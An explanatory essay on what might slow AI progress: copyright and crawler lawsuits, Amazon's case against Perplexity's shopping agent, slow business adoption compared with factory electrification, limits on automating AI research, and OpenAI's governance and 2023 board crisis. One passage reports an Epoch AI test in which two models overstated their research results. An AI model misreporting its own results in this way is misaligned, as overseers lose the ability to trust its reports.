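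Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a ruler who can safely tax a new technology gains little by blocking it, which helps explain the pattern. Similarly, a novelist or record company with a secure copyright can collect a fee from AI developers. Thomson Reuters had less to gain from a fee because ROSS meant to take its Westlaw customers.

### Websites that shut out crawlers and agents

Developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A website can post a file asking developers to keep their crawlers away, but developers can ignore it. Reddit, a discussion forum, agreed in 2024 to let Google use its posts for a reported $60 million a year and made a separate deal with OpenAI. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for using Reddit's data without an agreement. In September 2026 a court narrowed that case to breach of contract, interference with contract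 and unfair competition, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*.

Reddit also pursues companies that collect data for others. It has sued Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, accusing it of collecting data for the AI search company Perplexity. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that on or shortly before 3 December a New York judge let most of the suit proceed.

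AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying shoes instead of only answering questions, are a newer problem for websites. Amazon's suit against Perplexity is the first to bring agents' access to websites before a federal appeals court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

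Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian one. It complained that Perplexity's Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and created security risks. Perplexity suggested a different motive, telling reporters that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. As the defendant, Perplexity has an interest in saying this, but Amazon does sell advertising on its pages and has separately complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations.

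On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity over its Comet browser. In her view, a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had not authorised the access. She gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court to intervene, according to Ticong in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who enters a computer system, and that the user had entered Amazon's system, using the Assistant as a tool. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon had claimed, among other harms, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The court thought an injunction would "needlessly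 limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court turned down another request from Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling resembles the Hush-A-Phone decision of 1956, in which a court let telephone customers use a harmless attachment that AT&T had forbidden. Amazon's dispute took nine months, compared with almost eight years for Hush-A-Phone. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrower because it leaves Amazon free to sue for breach of contract, and an agent might still break the hacking law if its developer's servers contacted Amazon directly.

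On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent made by Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violated the conditions the shoppers had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

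Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main investors, so it is very unlikely to be trying to stop AI in general. It wants to decide which agents can use its store and on what terms. Like AT&T, it can refuse a connection, but its customers can shop elsewhere. If many large sites blocked agents, the agents would be less useful and earn less for their developers, but developers could still train better models without Amazon's permission.

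### Whether a court could still cause a long delay

Developers could still lose in court. Alsup and Chhabria are trial judges, so their rulings do not bind other courts. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in New York in November 2026. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that nobody has "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to training (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). If an appeals court adopted Chhabria's view of market harm, owners could threaten developers with damages for whole libraries, up to a legal maximum of more than $1 trillion for 7 million books.

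No court is likely to award anything near that. Owners can usually claim statutory damages only for works registered in time, which is one reason the Anthropic settlement covered far fewer than 7 million books. But a company facing even a small chance of such a verdict will pay a lot to avoid it, and investors dislike risks they cannot measure.

Smaller developers are more exposed to copyright costs. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) thought the largest AI companies could manage $3,000 per work, but perhaps not others. Expensive licences could therefore protect the leading developers from competition, which might slow progress in the way Frey fears, even though the leaders would carry on.

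Those leaders have several ways around a ruling against them. The simplest is to buy licences, which many owners have already agreed to sell. Developers can also train on synthetic data generated by other models, although those models may have learned from the disputed works. They could move training to a country with looser rules, such as Japan, which has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019. An American court could still act against a company that sells its products in the United States, so moving abroad would help only if the finished model did not infringe.

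Delay also helps the developers. In the almost three years since The New York Times sued, OpenAI has replaced the models named in the complaint several times. An order to destroy those models would now do OpenAI little harm unless the order also covered their successors.

Bloomberg Law's *An Anthropic Deal Won’t Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* points out that licensed streaming services followed after courts shut down Napster, a service for sharing music files. However, people waited between two and seven years for a good legal replacement, since Napster closed in 2001, Apple's iTunes Store opened in 2003 and Spotify launched in 2008. AI developers have far more money than Napster had and already have licences from some copyright owners. A defeat on appeal would probably cost them billions of dollars and perhaps delay them by some months while they retrained their models. A delay of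 several years would require judges to enforce a shutdown while most owners were asking for payment.

| | Copyright owners | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Mostly to be paid; Thomson Reuters wanted to keep out a direct competitor | Control over its shop and customers, and probably protection of its advertising |
| Means | Lawsuits, statutory damages, and licences that limit what a model can do | Hacking and contract law, and technical blocking |
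| Length of delay | None visible for large language models; permanent for ROSS's product | Less than five months for Perplexity under the injunction (March–August 2026), if it took effect at all; Amazon began blocking Muse in September 2026 |
| What ended it | Fair-use rulings, settlements and licences | The Ninth Circuit, for the injunction |

The Anthropic case also bears on Goertzel's premise that companies can act together. A class action lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so thousands of authors and publishers could act together without having to organize themselves. They had the kind of collective power that Goertzel's argument depends on, and they used it to obtain $3,000 a book. Owners claimed payment for about 91% of the books.

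## Slow adoption of AI inside ordinary companies

Most companies neither build AI nor own anything that could stop it. They can still delay its effects by taking years to work out how to use it, even if nobody in the company opposes it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such delays will make AI's transformation of the economy take decades.

### Four speed limits

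In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on an essay of the same name that he co-wrote, Narayanan divides AI's route from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
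| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A model's test scores relate only to the first stage. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. For the third stage, he cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The fourth stage is the least predictable because it often requires many organisations to change together. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

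In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. They also say that "normal" does not mean minor, and they compare AI to electricity.

### How long factories took to electrify

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine, which drove the machines through long shafts and belts. Engineers could see by 1900 that electricity would transform this arrangement, but David (1990) jokes that an observer at the time might have found dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. The horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* show how slowly factories switched to electricity.

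| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 4% to 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1929 | 82% |

Devine (1983) puts the 1929 share slightly lower, at about 78%, and dates the first electric motor in a factory to 45 years earlier.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to the factories that already existed. An owner with a serviceable steam-powered plant had already paid for it, so a new electric plant had to save enough to cover its whole cost. Many owners compromised by adding electric motors to the old system, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. They saved some energy but kept the old building and way of working.

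The large gains came in the 1920s, when companies built new factories and gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order the work required. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Motors already supplied half of factory power when this surge began, so the number of factories using electricity would have been a poor measure of how much electricity had changed them.

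Regional power stations also made electricity much cheaper after about 1914. At about the same time, the end of mass immigration from Europe pushed industrial wages, relative to other prices, 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave owners another reason to rebuild. Nobody had to oppose electricity for its adoption to be slow. The owners' reasoning resembles the replacement effect, because they compared the new technology with an old one that was still profitable.

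AI differs from electricity in ways that could shorten the delay. A company can start using a new model the day it comes out, without putting up a building, and the model can help redesign the company's work, which an electric motor could not do. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That objection is fair, because although electrification shows that a very useful technology can take 40 years to spread, AI may not take as long.

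### How many companies use AI

About a fifth of U.S. businesses use AI, according to official surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a rate of 19.8% for early May 2026, ranging from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector. An analysis of the bureau's data by the office company WeWork, cited in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, shows the rate rising from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July.

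Far fewer companies have reorganised around AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues used a longer version of the Census survey to study what companies do with AI. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) covers a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on small companies that had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme, and RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) covers small and medium-sized European companies.

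| Survey | Companies using AI | How far it has changed them |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | 18% | 57% of users apply it in three or fewer business functions |
| Executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 | 69% | 89% report no effect on productivity in three years |
| Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | 86% | 18% of users have fully integrated it into their main operations |
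| European Union, published October 2026 | 42%, including automated management without AI | Most use it in a limited, experimental way |

The first column varies so much because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. Companies that join a training programme are unlikely to be typical, and only about 10% of the businesses in the Census sample responded. But the second column is much the same in every survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms.

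### Evidence of very fast uptake

Some figures suggest that companies are adopting AI quickly. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year, whereas electric motors gained about three points a year in their fastest decades. The comparison favors AI, because a company counts as a user even if it only has AI draft a few advertisements, while the figures for motors measure horsepower, a capacity to do work. Finland is also ahead of most of Europe. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of businesses across the European Union used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

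Official American surveys may also have missed a lot of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and many managers would not have counted writing emails. It now asks about any business function. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* estimates that 46.6% of businesses use AI, but the financial technology company relies on its own spending data, which may not represent businesses in general. Workers also use AI without a company policy on it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) states that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with 18% of firms at the end of that year.

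Narayanan and Kapoor find most evidence of this kind unconvincing. They point out that ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users but about another year to reach 200 million, and that almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The first example is weaker now, because ChatGPT kept growing quickly. Their distinction between having a tool and changing how one works has held up better. People have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity, but most companies seem to be using it without reorganizing their work, much as early factories attached electric motors to their old drive shafts.

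### What holds companies back

A company that uses AI is still responsible for the results. A doctor who relies on a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis can be sued for malpractice, and professional codes and medical device rules further limit how AI can be used. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI for tasks such as transcribing their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than in 2023.

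Businesses normally insure against lawsuits, but some insurers now exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. A company with such a clause in its policy must pay those claims itself or find separate cover. This matters much more to a firm whose AI advises customers than to one that uses AI to summarise meetings. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because they set prices from records of past losses and have few such records for AI.

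RTTNews reports that European companies named high costs, legal uncertainty and a lack of expertise as the main barriers to adopting AI, and that almost half did not trust automated systems with decisions about staff. Some professions have been slow to change even where AI does well. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task.

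McElheran (2025), a study of American manufacturers conducted with the Census Bureau, found that a company's performance tends to fall after it deploys AI and improve only later. A manager who must show good results this year therefore has another reason to let other companies go first. Many managers also know little about the technology. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

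Staff resistance is harder to find in the surveys. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19% of workers in American small businesses said employees had mostly driven the use of AI, while 11% said their organisation had. Workers may be relaxed about AI because they don't expect it to harm them. In the four-country study, executives predicted that AI would reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, while American employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. If the executives are right, some resistance may emerge later.

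### Whether slow users can slow the developers

Hardly any of this affects a frontier developer's own research. A developer can attempt recursive self-improvement by using a new model in its own laboratory, without convincing a hospital or an insurer to adopt it. Developers already plan to do this.

Adoption would matter more if AI had to learn from wide use. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in isolation from the real world. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. If he is right, companies that adopt AI slowly would deprive developers of the experience their systems need. But an AI can practise programming and AI research inside the company that develops it, and self-improvement needs those skills first.

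*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate events. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all jobs. Part of that 69-year gap probably comes from the survey's wording, since rephrasing a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

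Even inside a laboratory, though, some work may remain slow. Suppose a project takes one year, AI cannot speed up a share *s* of the work, and it does the rest *k* times faster. The project then takes *s + (1 − s)/k* years, so the whole speeds up by

*1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)*.

The gain can never exceed *1/s*, however large *k* becomes. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors in 1967. If AI automates 80% of the work, *s* is 20% and the gain is at most fivefold. If AI does that 80% only ten times faster, the gain is about 3.6-fold.

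OpenAI has published figures that allow a rough calculation. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. The first two rows below cover tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

| Work | Tasks completed by agents | Most that the work could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks, March 2026 | 23% | 1.3 times |
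| Research tasks, October 2026 | 46% | 1.9 times |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.8 times |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 1.3 times |

The last column assumes that a completed task takes no human time, that a failed one saves none, and that these tasks represent the whole job. The first assumption overstates the speedup, because somebody has to check the work. The third probably does too, because staff are likely to hand over the tasks that suit an agent. The second understates it, because a half-finished task can still be useful. A project made up equally of the last two kinds of work would speed up by at most 2.1 times, which is much closer to the figure for the slower kind than to the figure for the faster one.

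The formula also assumes that researchers go on doing the same work. With cheap agents, they can run experiments they would never have had time for, or choose projects that need less of the slow work. *s* is also falling. Moving from 80% to 90% automation doubles the limit from five to ten, and moving to 95% doubles it again, so the last few percentage points matter most. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46% is close to that threshold, but it counts tasks of a few hours, and research also involves choosing which questions to study.

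In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested one of those harder parts by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior exposure to the human method, so they were not inventing it from scratch.

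The 15% is a share of an improvement, not of working time, so it does not fit into the formula. But the test suggests a plausible candidate for *s*, which is the share of researchers' time spent inventing methods. If that share is 10% and AI cannot help with it, research can speed up tenfold at most, which would still compress ten years of progress into one. A bottleneck of this size would therefore allow a very fast intelligence explosion, though not an instant one.

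In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgment looks less safe now that agents' success at OpenAI has doubled in seven months. They also argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

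### What slow adoption can still delay

Slow adoption by ordinary companies could limit the money AI laboratories have for research. In late 2025 Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that large technology firms would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030 and would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify it. AI revenue was then about $50 billion a year, and consumers would probably supply only a fraction of the amount needed. Revenue has grown fast since then, but most of the remaining shortfall still has to be filled by businesses. If they continue to use AI for only a few tasks each, developers may struggle to pay for the computing power their research needs, though investors who expect later revenue could fund them for some time.

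Physical experiments set another limit. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including eight years of patient trials. An AI that did everything else instantly would make the process only 1.25 times faster. Computer chips and power stations also take years to build. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 46% chance that the world would expand production of both enough, partly because investors might refuse to spend so much on an uncertain return. Investors have since been much more willing to spend than that concern implied.

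Slow adoption most directly delays economic growth. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% between 2026 and 2028, which is far from transformative. This affects Goertzel's argument because money would lose its meaning only if goods became abundant, which would first require changes in farming, manufacturing and construction. Self-improving AI could therefore exist for years before shareholders saw much sign that scarcity was ending, and until then they would have no reason to resist it.

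| | Electric power in factories | AI in ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Old steam-powered plants still paid | Cost, legal risk and uncertainty about what AI is for, with little wish to stop it |
| Means | Keeping old buildings and methods | Not using AI, or using it for a few tasks without reorganising |
| Length of delay | About 35 years from the first factory motor to half of factory power (1884–1919) | Continuing in late 2026 for the wider economy; none visible yet in AI research |
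| What ended it | Cheaper electricity, dearer labour and new factories | Nothing yet, though use is rising quickly in some countries |

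## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the limits of company law

Customers who adopt AI slowly can do little to slow a frontier developer's own research, but the developer's directors could slow it. OpenAI's founders tried to make sure that its directors would do so if necessary. The founders put a nonprofit in charge, limited investors' returns and promised to give way to a safer rival. Whether such arrangements can work depends partly on company law. If the law required directors to put profit above everything else, as Goertzel's second premise seems to suggest, a board that wanted to slow down would have to break the law.

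### What the law asks of directors

Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919, is the best-known case on shareholder primacy, the doctrine that directors should run a company for its shareholders' profit. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that his company could build more factories and sell cheaper cars. Two minority shareholders, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, sued. The court agreed with them that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the new factories, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

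The leading modern case, eBay v. Newmark, comes from Delaware, where OpenAI's for-profit company and most other large American companies are incorporated. The two men who controlled Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, wanted to preserve its community spirit even after their deaths. They adopted a plan that would have diluted eBay's 28% stake in the company if eBay bought more shares. In 2010 Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down. He held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. He did not order Craigslist to charge for its free advertisements.

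Directors who want to slow down therefore need a reason connected to the company's interests, and almost any sensible reason will do. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith, and they intervene only in cases such as a conflict of interest or gross negligence. In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued, alleging that the team was losing money because its president refused to install floodlights, although all 19 other major league teams played night games at home. The president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court refused to overrule him. An AI developer's directors could defend a delay much more easily, by pointing to lawsuits, regulation or the damage that an accident would do to the business.

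The law also rarely requires directors to hold back. They may not knowingly break the law for profit, and in Delaware they must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that ignored reports of dangerous AI could face a similar suit. But the duty is only to monitor risks, so directors who receive such reports and decide to carry on have usually fulfilled it.

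Since 2013, Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The statute gives directors wide discretion over that balance and gives the public no right to sue. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Fortune's *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, so a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion.

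So company law almost never obliges directors either to race or to resist. Craigslist's owners lost because they were open about their purpose and used their control against another shareholder. Most of the pressure to race comes from shareholders who can elect new directors, investors who can refuse to provide more money, and employees who can leave. OpenAI's founders tried to remove the threat of shareholders electing new directors.

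### The brakes OpenAI started with

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders who could vote its directors out for giving up profits. By 2019 it had found that the most capable systems needed enormous computing power and that it would have to raise billions of dollars. It created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The documents that investors signed began with a notice that the mission came first, even at the expense of their stake. They also warned that the role of money after AGI might be uncertain.

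OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that without a cap, the company might be tempted to pursue unlimited value by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The reasoning is sound for very large returns. Suppose a careful plan would certainly return 100 times investors' money, while a reckless plan has an even chance of returning 1,000 times or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns an average of 500 times their money. With the cap of 100 times, it returns an average of only 50, so investors should prefer the careful plan.

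A cap as high as 100 times the investment still leaves investors a reason to take smaller gambles. Given a choice between a certain return of 20 times their money and a 50% chance of 100 times, they would do better on average with the gamble. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would also rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling roughly every four years.

The second brake was OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An ordinary company that gave its work to a competitor would risk a shareholder lawsuit, so this promise made use of OpenAI's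 structure.

OpenAI could easily avoid the promise, though. It decides for itself which rivals count as safety-conscious and how close they are, and the promise doesn't apply if OpenAI expects to reach AGI first. Keeping the promise wouldn't necessarily delay AGI, either. The leading project would gain OpenAI's researchers and perhaps its computers, which could bring AGI sooner. Keeping the promise might still make the final stage safer, because the leader would have one fewer competitor.

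It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise still stands. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. But the charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website that September.

### The clause that would have cut off Microsoft

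In July 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's main commercial partner, with rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. Those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces seven years of changes to this clause.

| Date | How the companies would settle whether AGI had arrived |
|---|---|
| 2018, in the charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
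| 2023, in an unpublished agreement | OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
| April 2026 | The question no longer affects Microsoft's licence or payments |

The 2023 version removed most of the risk to Microsoft. Even if a machine outperformed people at nearly everything, the contract would not treat it as AGI until it could earn enough to pay the early investors the maximum they could receive. The October 2025 terms further protected Microsoft by letting it pursue AGI alone or with other partners, according to Microsoft (2025). Under the latest terms, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026).

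This clause could not have slowed research much even if it had survived. It gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration, but both companies could keep building in the meantime. It is still useful evidence about Goertzel's argument because it put a large corporation close to the position he imagined. Under the contract, AGI threatened part of Microsoft's income years before it could threaten money in general. Microsoft kept investing and negotiated until the threat was gone, rather than trying to prevent AGI.

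### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit board's strongest means of slowing the company was its power to dismiss the people running it. In November 2023, four of the board's six members used that power against the other two, chief executive Sam Altman and chairman Greg Brockman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

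On the evening of 16 November, one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman to ask him to join a video call the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). The board had meanwhile asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to take over.

On Friday the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, learned of it a minute before the public. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay as an employee, but he resigned that night.

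On Saturday, investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital pressed for Altman's return, according to Raconteur. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

Altman visited the office on Sunday, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit.

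On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's shares rose 2% to a record high.

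On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

### Why the board gave way

The directors lost, but not because the law was against them. The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion. Investors had no votes to remove the directors, and no court ordered Altman's return.

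The threat of a mass resignation was probably decisive. The board could appoint a chief executive, but OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, and the board could not make them stay. Investors had been pressing since Saturday without success, and the deal came about a day after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of some of their shares. Press reports at the time said that Thrive Capital was arranging to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

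Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Hundreds of people would normally have trouble finding similar work together in a week, and they would need vast computing power to continue their research. Microsoft had the computers and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so by hiring the staff it could have taken over much of OpenAI without buying it.

The letter alleged that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This may have been legally correct, since the charter says that OpenAI's main duty is to humanity. But destroying OpenAI would not have slowed AI much if its staff had moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit could restrain them. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023), said on the Monday that removing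 Altman might only shift the rapid pace of commercialisation out of OpenAI.

There is only poor evidence that the crisis was a failed attempt to slow AI down, though many people have described it that way. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The new board had hired the firm, which is a reason for some caution. But Shear, whom the old board had chosen, also said there had been no specific disagreement about safety and that the board did not oppose selling AI products.

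Safety did contribute to the mistrust. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, gives an example from winter 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Even a board that doesn't yet want to slow down needs reliable safety information to judge when it should.

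The case is weaker evidence than it first appears because it shows only that employees and a rival employer could overturn a poorly explained dismissal. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, had not warned important partners and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. If the directors had published evidence of a serious danger and asked for a six-month delay, more employees might have supported them.

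### The 2025 restructuring

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because state law protects charitable assets. Former employees and other charities asked them to block the plan (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of its for-profit arm, which would still become a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025).

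The companies and the two attorneys general completed the deal in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, leaving roughly 47% for employees and other investors. The deal removed the cap on profits, so if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, investors will keep gains that the 2019 arrangement would have sent to the nonprofit.

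In return, the attorneys general obtained 20 commitments. Under the most important one, directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh a dangerous model's expected revenue against its risks, but OpenAI's directors may not consider that revenue.

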